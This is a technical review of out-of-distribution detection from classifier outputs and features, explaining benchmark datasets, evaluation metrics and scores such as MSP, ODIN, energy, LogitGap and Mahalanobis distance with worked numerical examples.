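# Out-of-distribution detection from the representations of multi-class classifiers, in images, text and speech

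## What a classifier computes and how out-of-distribution detection is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). The task comes up most often with classifiers, neural networks that sort images, texts or recordings into a fixed list of classes. A classifier returns one of its classes for any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Unless it has some way to reject inputs, it labels each selfie as a dish. The same behaviour can be dangerous in a self-driving car.

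A detector could use a separate model of the training data. It takes less computation to reduce the classifier's own outputs and internal activations, which already summarise the input, to a single number. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established this approach in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, using the probability of the top class as the number and testing it on images, text and speech.

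### From an input to class probabilities

Let x be the input, for instance a photograph. The network's layers turn x into a vector h, the activations just before the last layer. These are the features. In ResNet-50, an image network that recurs throughout this literature, h has 2,048 entries. The last layer is linear and computes

z = Wh + b,

where the matrix W has one row of weights per class and b holds one constant per class. Each entry of z is the logit of one class: a weighted sum of the features, plus the constant. The softmax function then turns the K logits into K probabilities:

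p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Every p_k is positive, and together they add up to 1. All of this probability goes to the known classes, because no row of W, and therefore no logit, stands for "none of these". Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs computes logits of 3 for cat and 0 for dog. Softmax gives 95% cat and 5% dog. Logits of 8 and 5 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The 95% compares cat with dog and does not measure whether the photograph shows an animal at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane, which a cat–dog classifier can label with high probability if it happens to share the features that distinguish the two animals.

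Adding a "none of these" class does not solve the problem, because training it requires examples of everything outside the known classes. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* notes that any collection of outliers covers only a small part of those possible inputs.

A classifier's probabilities can be far off. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits with an error rate under 2%, and it gave the top class a probability of 91% on average. Real digits tended to score even higher, so although the top probability was worthless as a measure of confidence, it was of some use for ranking inputs, and detection depends only on the ranking.

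### The detector and what it should reject

A detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold λ. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a higher score means x is more likely ID, and the detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise flags it as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used common benchmark for image detectors, uses an equivalent rule with the sign reversed. An operator can set λ from ID data alone, for example so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and research focuses on S.

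Most of the scores are post-hoc, meaning that they work on an already trained classifier. They need no retraining and leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. The formulas themselves need no OOD examples, but many have settings to tune, and benchmarks may use OOD examples to choose them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a small validation set that includes OOD images from classes that do not appear in the final test.

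Most of the literature is about detecting semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class absent from the training data. Researchers usually distinguish this from covariate shift, which changes only appearance, style or recording conditions, so the correct label stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution, so the classifier should handle the blur and a detector that rejects the picture has made a mistake. However, Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging, where a cautious system might reasonably refuse any image that departs from its training conditions, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) aims to detect both kinds of shift.

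Even that notion is imprecise. If the training classes include "dog", for example, a breed missing from the training photographs could be counted as a new class or as a dog. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) observes that benchmarks treat such cases inconsistently, so some contain OOD images that are trivial to spot and others contain images that no detector could be expected to catch.

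Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs don't. *COOkeD* (2025) ties the distinction to the kinds of shift, with near-OOD data differing from ID data only in meaning and far-OOD data also differing in general appearance. For a classifier of ten everyday objects and animals, photographs of bottles and apples are near, and printed digits are far. With 1,000 varied training classes, resemblance is harder to judge, so Zhang and colleagues called a dataset "near" if existing detectors did badly on it. "Near" therefore means something slightly different in that setting than it does with ten classes.

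Six image datasets recur in these tests. The roles listed are those in OpenOOD v1.5.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour images in 10 classes, such as bird and truck | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 similar images in 100 other classes | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds | ID |
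| Places365 | Photographs of scenes, indoors and outdoors | Far-OOD for the CIFAR sets |
| iNaturalist | Photographs of plants and animals | Far-OOD for ImageNet-1K |
| Textures | Images of surface patterns | Far-OOD for all three ID sets |

Datasets paired in this way can overlap, and Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,305 images from Places365 because their content matched CIFAR classes.

### Neighbouring tasks

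Finding misclassified inputs is a different problem from OOD detection, although the same score is often used for both. A misclassified input belongs to one of the known classes, but the classifier assigned it to the wrong one. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their score on each problem separately. A single evaluation can mix the two. A detector that gives low scores to all hard inputs will flag many ID images that the classifier gets wrong, and may look like a good OOD detector mainly because correctly classified ID images score so high. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also report how well each detector distinguishes OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs and, separately, from misclassified ones.

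One-class anomaly detection uses training data from a single "normal" class, such as flawless parts from one assembly line, so its methods have no multi-class classifier to use.

Open-set recognition is the task closest to OOD detection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, define it as classifying inputs from known classes while also scoring whether an input belongs to any known class. Yang and colleagues regard the detection problem as the same in both tasks. The two differ mostly in how they are tested. Open-set studies usually split one dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and holding out the other four, while OOD studies take a whole dataset as ID and use others as OOD. Splitting one dataset keeps image style constant, so a detector cannot succeed by detecting a different camera or resolution, but it leaves few classes to work with.

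### Measuring a detector

Take five ID inputs and five OOD inputs with these scores:

- ID: 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55
- OOD: 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. The top three ID inputs score higher than all five OOD inputs, the fourth scores higher than four, and the last scores higher than two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

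FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.55. Three of the five OOD inputs are then accepted, and FPR95 is 60%. Most of this is due to the single ID input that scored 0.55, since a threshold of 0.80 would have accepted only one OOD input. FPR95 is thus sensitive to the lowest-scoring ID inputs, whose effect AUROC largely averages out. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) contains an early and much-noticed use of FPR95. Its method cut the rate from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

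Papers differ on which class they call "positive". The definition above treats ID as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging every input that scores up to 0.85. That also flags two of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

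AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. When ID is the positive class, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs accepted. A simple way to compute the area is to place the threshold at each ID score in turn and average the precision. For the three highest ID scores, precision is 1. At 0.80, the detector accepts four ID inputs and one OOD input, so precision is 4/5. At 0.55, precision is 5/8. The average is 88.5%.

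Now suppose OOD inputs are ten times as common but score just as before, so that each OOD score appears ten times. The detector is no better or worse at telling the two groups apart, yet AUPR changes considerably:

| Metric | 5 ID, 5 OOD | 5 ID, 50 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| FPR95 (ID positive) | 60% | 60% |
| AUPR, ID positive | 88.5% | 69% |
| AUPR, OOD positive | 85% | 98% |
| AUPR of guessing, ID positive | 50% | 9% |

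McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that show where the base rate enters. AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. In the example, these rates are 0, 0, 0, 20% and 60%, which average 16%. The formula for AUPR divides each rate by the share of all inputs above that threshold, averages the results, multiplies the average by the share of negatives, and subtracts the product from 1. Both shares depend on the mix of ID and OOD inputs.

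An AUPR figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, AUPR was 89% with ID as positive, compared with 33% for guessing, and 97% with OOD as positive, compared with 67% for guessing. They included AUPR because they thought AUROC poorly suited to groups of very unequal size. McDermott and colleagues reject this common opinion. In their analysis, AUROC rises equally when any misordered pair of neighbouring scores is corrected, while AUPR rises more for corrections near the top of the ranking. The better metric depends on which mistakes matter most, not on imbalance alone.

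The base rate, or the share of inputs that are OOD, still matters a great deal when running a detector. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 4.3% receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It catches about 96 of the 100, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495, so roughly five in six alarms are false. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects this, and Krumpl and colleagues note that the base rate is unknown in practice.

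### Why features for known classes might reveal unknown ones

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes. The claim that its features also help with classes absent from training is empirical and needs an explanation.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for why the largest logit tends to be lower for unfamiliar objects. Many features respond to a pattern typical of some known class and stay near zero when the pattern is missing. An unfamiliar object contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features, and the largest logit, a weighted sum of features, tends to fall. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features exceeded a fixed activation level for images of those classes, compared with about six for images of the four held-out classes. If this explanation is right, a detector based on the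 largest logit responds to a lack of familiar features, not to anything novel in the image, and should fail on an unknown object that has enough familiar features.

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

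More accurate classifiers are not always better at out-of-distribution detection. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on unknown ones across the small standard open-set benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues later compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet-1K. Average AUROC rose with accuracy only up to an accuracy of about 76%, the level of the ordinary training recipe, and then fell slightly.

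Accuracy also doesn't show which distinctions the classes require. To separate the many dog breeds in ImageNet-1K, a network needs features for ear shape and coat texture, so Long and colleagues consider an unseen breed a fair test for it. CIFAR-10 has a single class for all dogs, so a network can classify its images perfectly without any feature that varies by breed. If the network has no such feature, no score computed from its features can detect a new breed.

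## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors use only the logits, or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Most work without access to the classifier's weights, hidden layers or training data. They differ mainly in whether they use the overall level of the logits, the differences between them, or both.

A four-class classifier might give an ID image the logits (9, 8.8, 8.6, 0) and an OOD image the logits (4, 0, 0, 0). These indicate that the ID image strongly resembles three similar classes, while the OOD image resembles a single class less strongly.

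### Maximum softmax probability

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class:

MSP = exp(z_max) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(z_max) gives MSP as 1 divided by the sum of exp(z_k − z_max) over all classes. MSP therefore depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. For the ID image the sum is 1 + 0.82 + 0.67 + 0.0001, so MSP is about 0.40. For the OOD image it is 1 + 3 × 0.018, so MSP is about 0.95. MSP ranks the two images in the wrong order because the ID image scores low only because three known classes share its probability.

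MSP nevertheless did well in the first image experiments. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them against SUN, a dataset of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. AUROC was 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100. For a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, AUROC was 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 85% against printed letters. AUROC was still 90% against the random noise mentioned earlier, even though the classifier's average confidence on that noise was 91%.

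A classifier is calibrated if its top probability matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. Detection does not require calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. If a digit classifier gave every digit a top probability of 99% and every noise image 91%, it would be far too confident about the noise, but a threshold of 95% would still separate the two groups perfectly. AUROC also depends only on the ranking, so squaring the probabilities, or applying any other strictly increasing function to them, leaves it unchanged.

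Recent figures for MSP are lower and vary between training runs. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 86.1% for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifiers tested against CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds. The average against SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, was 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Networks trained by the same recipe differed in how often they labelled house numbers as animals or vehicles with high confidence. Comparing two scores on the same network removes part of this variation, but a one-point lead on a single network is weak evidence that one score is better.

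### ODIN

ODIN is the method with which Liang and colleagues achieved the large reduction in FPR95 described earlier. It still uses the top probability as its score, but changes both the softmax and the image. The change to softmax is to divide every logit by a temperature T:

S_T = exp(z_max/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

Training uses T = 1, and ODIN often uses T = 1,000. Such a high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, so all scores are close to 1/K. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with calibration, which also divides logits by a temperature, but a much lower one. ODIN's probabilities are useless as estimates of how likely each class is, but detection depends on how the scores rank the inputs, and a high temperature can change that ranking.

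For large T, the score is approximately

S_T ≈ 1 / (K − A/T + B/(2T²)),

where A is the sum of the gaps z_max − z_k and B is the sum of their squares. A larger A raises the score and a larger B lowers it. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a larger B than OOD images with the same A. They attribute this to known classes that resemble each other. When a CIFAR-10 classifier processes a photograph of a dog, the logit for cat is close behind the one for dog, while those for car and truck are far below.

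Suppose the dog's logits are (5, 4, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar image has logits (3, 0, 0, 0). At T = 1 the dog scores 0.72 and the unfamiliar image 0.87, so the unfamiliar image wrongly scores higher. At a high temperature, B has little effect and the average gap determines the order. The average gap is 3.67 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog now correctly scores higher. But a high temperature does not always help. In the example at the start of this section, the average gap is 3.2 for the ID image and 4 for the OOD image, and ODIN's temperature leaves them in the wrong order.

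ODIN also makes a small change to the image:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of log S_T with respect to x).

The perturbation moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The network then processes the perturbed image x', and the detector uses the resulting score. To a first approximation, log S_T rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores rise more. The step can't be done from the outputs alone because it requires access to the network's gradients and a second pass through the network.

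The gains were much larger when the OOD images came from a different dataset than the training images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet images, FPR95 fell from 67.8% with MSP to 17.3%. With 80 CIFAR-100 classes for training and the other 20 as OOD, it fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

Tuning also helped ODIN. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tested on the rest. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each OOD dataset its own ε, which is impossible if the operator does not know which OOD inputs will appear. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but ODIN has done worse in later comparisons.

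### MaxLogit and the energy score

MaxLogit is z_max, so it depends on the level of the top logit and not on the other logits. In the example it is 9 for the ID image and 4 for the OOD image, which is the right order. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with many similar classes, where familiar images often have their probability split between several labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, it made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.22% compared with 90.08% for MSP. MaxLogit also works when an image can have several labels and the classifier has no softmax.

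The energy score uses every logit:

energy = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The energy score takes its name from physics, where the same expression with a minus sign is a free energy. The score equals the MaxLogit score, z_max, plus an amount between 0 and log K that is larger when several logits are close to the maximum. The ID image scores about 9.91 and the OOD image about 4.05, so the ID image again scores higher, as it should.

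Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used a simple identity to explain why MSP does worse. Taking the logarithm of MSP gives

log MSP = z_max − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) = MaxLogit − energy.

MaxLogit minus the energy score is 9 − 9.91 = −0.91 for the ID image and 4 − 4.05 = −0.05 for the OOD image. Both scores tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels most of that useful signal. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

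Liu, Owens and colleagues also argue that the energy score reflects how common an input is in the training data. One can define a probability density proportional to exp(energy score), but training a classifier does not fit that density to the data, because the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit of one image raises its energy score by 10 and leaves the loss unchanged. Training tends to raise the top logit of ID images because it pushes up the logit of the correct class, but nothing guarantees that unfamiliar images will have lower top logits.

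A classifier's largest logit is often higher, on average, for in-distribution inputs than for out-of-distribution ones. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the largest logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The mean was 9.02 for CIFAR-10 images, 7.69 for CIFAR-100 and 5.51 for SVHN.

Liu, Owens and colleagues compared energy with MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets. Average FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, but AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on Textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Unlike MSP, the energy score got worse at high temperatures. A possible reason is that, as the temperature T grows, the energy score ranks inputs by their average logit, which Liang, Hou and colleagues found to be similar for ID and OOD images.

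### Generalized entropy

MSP uses the other probabilities only through their total. Entropy measures how the probability is spread across classes, and is zero when one class has all of it. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a version that is especially sensitive to small probabilities:

GEN = −(sum over the M most probable classes of p^γ (1 − p)^γ).

The GEN paper sets γ to 0.1 and, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, M to 100. With this γ, a class with a probability of 50% contributes 0.87 to the sum, and a class with a probability of 0.1% still contributes 0.50. GEN therefore responds to slight departures from certainty that barely change MSP. This sensitivity is also why GEN needs the limit M. If 900 classes each had a probability of one in a million, they would together add about 226 to the sum, and random variation among them could outweigh the differences between the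 most probable classes.

Like MSP, GEN discards the overall level of the logits. It also gets the running example wrong, scoring the ID image −2.95 and the OOD image −2.74. It still did better than the logit scores on most of the ImageNet classifiers that Liu, Lochman and Zach tested. On Swin, an image transformer, average AUROC was 91.5% for GEN, 88.4% for MaxLogit, 87.8% for energy and 87.6% for MSP. On ViT-B/16, another transformer, energy had the highest average, 94.9%, compared with 94.3% for GEN. So whether the level of the logits helps depends on the network.

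The paper shows how γ and M affect results on the same OOD datasets as its main comparison, which could favour GEN. However, Liu, Lochman and Zach also tested GEN on two further scene datasets, where it remained about one point ahead of the other post-hoc scores.

### The logit gap and current results

LogitGap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the average difference between the largest logit and the others:

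LogitGap = ((z_max − z_2) + … + (z_max − z_K)) / (K − 1),

with the logits sorted from largest to smallest. Their reason for using it is that OOD images tend to have both a lower top logit and higher remaining logits. In the CIFAR-10 classifier described above, the other logits averaged −0.12 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.84 for SVHN.

LogitGap computed over all classes equals A/(K − 1). Because A determines ODIN's ranking at very high temperatures, this version of LogitGap is the limit of ODIN's temperature scaling without the change to the image. Liang, Hou and colleagues prove that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of MSP with a temperature above 2(K − 1), or 1,998 for 1,000 classes. At such temperatures the two scores rank inputs almost identically, so the theorem does not establish an advantage over ordinary MSP.

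The new step is to average over only the N largest logits, because the values of the lowest ones overlap heavily between ID and OOD images. Liang, Hou and colleagues set N to 20% of the classes when there are many and 50% when there are few. Alternatively, they choose N using up to 100 ID images and artificial outliers, which they make by mixing the features of those images and sometimes adding noise.

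They compared the scores on ResNet-50 classifiers under the OpenOOD protocol. Average AUROC, in per cent, was as follows (a dash means that the comparison did not include the score):

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.83 | 78.60 | 84.62 |
| ODIN | 86.26 | 79.49 | 83.58 |
| MaxLogit | 89.90 | 80.14 | 84.33 |
| Energy | 90.00 | – | 84.03 |
| GEN | 90.30 | – | – |
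| LogitGap | 90.62 | 80.28 | 84.65 |

LogitGap ranks first in every column, but on ImageNet-1K it leads the 2016 baseline by only 0.03 points. Its lead was larger with CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with written class names. CLIP's average AUROC on three difficult OOD datasets was 79.4% with LogitGap using the chosen N, 77.2% with the equivalent of MSP and 77.0% with MaxLogit.

On CIFAR-10, MSP had a lower FPR95 than energy (37.2% versus 48.3%), whereas Liu, Owens and colleagues had found energy far better. The two comparisons used different networks, and three of the six OOD datasets differed. They may also have defined FPR95 differently, since Liang, Hou and colleagues describe it with ID as the positive class, but the OpenOOD protocol treats OOD as positive.

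### When an unfamiliar input has large logits

All these scores fail if an OOD input produces a large enough top logit. The logits are Wh + b, so if b is zero, tripling every feature triples every logit. The OOD image's logits of (4, 0, 0, 0) then become (12, 0, 0, 0), although its features' relative sizes are unchanged.

| Score | ID (9, 8.8, 8.6, 0) | OOD (4, 0, 0, 0) | OOD, features tripled (12, 0, 0, 0) |
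|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| ODIN, T = 1,000, image unchanged | 0.2506 | 0.2508 | 0.2523 |
| MaxLogit | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| Energy | 9.91 | 4.05 | 12.00 |
| GEN, γ = 0.1, all classes | −2.95 | −2.74 | −1.24 |
| LogitGap, all classes | 3.2 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

MaxLogit and energy ranked the original pair correctly, but after the tripling every score puts the OOD image first.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite earlier findings that OOD inputs often produce abnormally high activations in the last hidden layer, which lead to overconfident predictions. These findings are compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's observation that unfamiliar objects activate fewer features, since a few very large activations can produce a large logit.

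Guglielmo and Masana also found that the energy score's performance varies greatly between ImageNet classifiers. Its AUROC was 84.0% on ResNet-50, 72.4% on ViT-B/16 and 59.4% on ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network. Capping unusually high activations before computing the score raised the ConvNeXt-B figure to 80.9%, which suggests that these activations caused much of the poor performance. Liu, Lochman and Zach's figure of 94.9% for energy also came from a ViT-B/16, but with a different mix of OOD datasets, so architecture does not explain all of the variation.

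Another remedy is to rescale the logits separately for each input. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) divide the sum of all activations by the sum of the largest ones, square the result, and multiply the logits by it before computing the energy score. An input whose activation is concentrated in a few features gets a smaller multiplier, so its score is usually lower. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, this raised average AUROC from 81.2% to 90.8%, a far larger gain than any output-only score achieved over MSP in the 2025 comparison. However, the method requires access to the features.

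## Distances to class means and training examples

The logits keep only part of the information in the features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reduces 512 features to 10 logits, so many different feature vectors produce the same logits, including some far from the features of any training image. Distance-based detectors compare an input's features with those of the training data. They need access to the network's hidden layers and to either the training examples or statistics computed from them.

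### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known detector of this kind. It starts with one pass over the training data, which yields two statistics of the features h:

- the mean μ_c of the feature vectors in each class c
- a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs, with μ_c the mean of each input's own class

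The covariance matrix describes how widely features vary around their class means in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a test input's features to class c is

D_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

If Σ is diagonal, this is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance of that feature. A difference of 1 therefore counts more in a feature that varies less across training inputs. The detection score is −min_c D_c(h), so an input scores high if it is close to at least one class mean.

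Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0). In both classes, the variance is 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. The point (2, 1) is directly above a class mean, at a squared distance of 1²/0.01 = 100. The point (0, 0) is halfway between the means, at a squared distance of 2²/1 = 4. If the features are Gaussian, 95% of ID inputs have a squared distance below a threshold somewhere between 5 and 6. With this threshold, the detector rejects (2, 1) and accepts (0, 0).

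In their full method, Lee and colleagues took the output of each block of layers, averaged every channel over the image, and computed a separate distance for each block. As in ODIN, they shifted the image slightly in the direction that raised its score. The final score was a weighted sum over the blocks, with weights fitted by logistic regression on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against SVHN, the distance in the last layer alone had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP and 96.7% for ODIN. Shifting the image raised it to 98.3%, and adding the other layers raised it to 99.1%. However, the OOD images used for tuning came from the same dataset as those in the test. When Lee and colleagues instead tuned the method on ID images altered to fool the classifier, its AUROC for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested against SVHN fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. ODIN, tuned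 the same way, reached 72.0%.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that most later work uses only the last layer's features. Recent results for "Mahalanobis" therefore usually come from a simpler detector than the one that produced the 2018 headline results.

### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by its connection to the softmax classifier. If the features of class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, their log density is −D_c(h)/2 plus a constant that is the same for every class. Expanding the distance gives

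D_c(h) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h does not depend on the class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. For equally common classes, those probabilities are the softmax of

z_c = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c/2.

This is linear in h, like the last layer of a classifier. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the first term would not cancel and the logits would be quadratic in h.

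In the two-feature example, the logits are 2h₁ − 2 and −2h₁ − 2, where h₁ is the horizontal feature. The vertical feature doesn't affect the logits, so softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.97% at both (2, 0) and (2, 1). The Mahalanobis detector can reject (2, 1) only because it keeps the term that cancels in the classifier.

Training a softmax classifier does not make its features Gaussian, even though Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" follow this distribution. As evidence, they reported that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using softmax. This indicates that the classes are well separated, but gives little information about the shape of each one.

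### What the Gaussian model assumes

The model assumes that each class forms a single Gaussian cluster. If the training images of a class formed two clusters, the class mean would fall in the gap between them, and an unfamiliar input at that mean would get the highest possible score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a standard statistical test to the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian shape at the 5% level. With thousands of examples per class, such a test can also reject the Gaussian shape because of small departures that hardly affect detection.

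The model also assumes that every class has the same spread. Müller and Hein measured how far the variance of individual classes departed from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The departure was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, an image transformer, and 0.05 for a ViT-B/16 trained with a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularisation. On NINCO, an OOD dataset for ImageNet-1K with ID images removed, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58.2% and the ViT had 31.3%, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier (87.1% compared with 84.5%).

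The Mahalanobis detector also needs enough data to estimate the covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for 2,048 features. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated two Gaussian classes with 2,000 features and the same spread. With 1,000 training points per class, the detector's AUROC was about 50%, even though the Gaussian model was correct. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis detector came close to that level.

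Sharing one covariance matrix across classes helps with this problem, because on CIFAR-10 the estimate can then use all 50,000 training images instead of the 5,000 in each class. Estimation errors also matter less for far-OOD inputs. In the simulations, points far enough from the training data stood out no matter how poor the estimate was.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

With hundreds of features, the distance includes many directions that may be unrelated to whether an input is unfamiliar. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined each direction separately for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images were clearly farther from the class means than ID images. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, but those directions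 contributed so much to the total that AUROC was only 75.0%.

Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

R_c(h) = D_c(h) − D_0(h).

Here D_0 uses the mean and covariance of the whole training set, and the score is −min_c R_c(h). Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, this is the log of a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the features fit the best class with how well they fit the training data as a whole. In the CIFAR-100 test, the subtraction nearly eliminated the contribution of the uninformative directions and raised AUROC to 81.1%.

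In the two-feature example, the overall mean is (0, 0). The overall variance is still 0.01 vertically, but it is 5 horizontally because the distance between the class means adds 4 to the within-class variance of 1.

| Point | Distance to nearest class | Overall distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, 1) | 100 | 100.8 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

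The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is now a relative distance of about 2.6, so the detector rejects (0, 0) and accepts (2, 1), the reverse of the original version. The vertical feature has the same variance within classes as overall, so it cancels out of the relative distance. Relative distance can detect inputs that fall between classes, but not those that are unusual only in ways that don't distinguish the classes.

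MSP misses the same points, since it also ignores the vertical feature. But relative distance detects points far beyond a class mean, which MSP misses. At (10, 0), for example, the relative distance is 64 − 20 = 44, while the softmax classifier's top probability is almost 100%.

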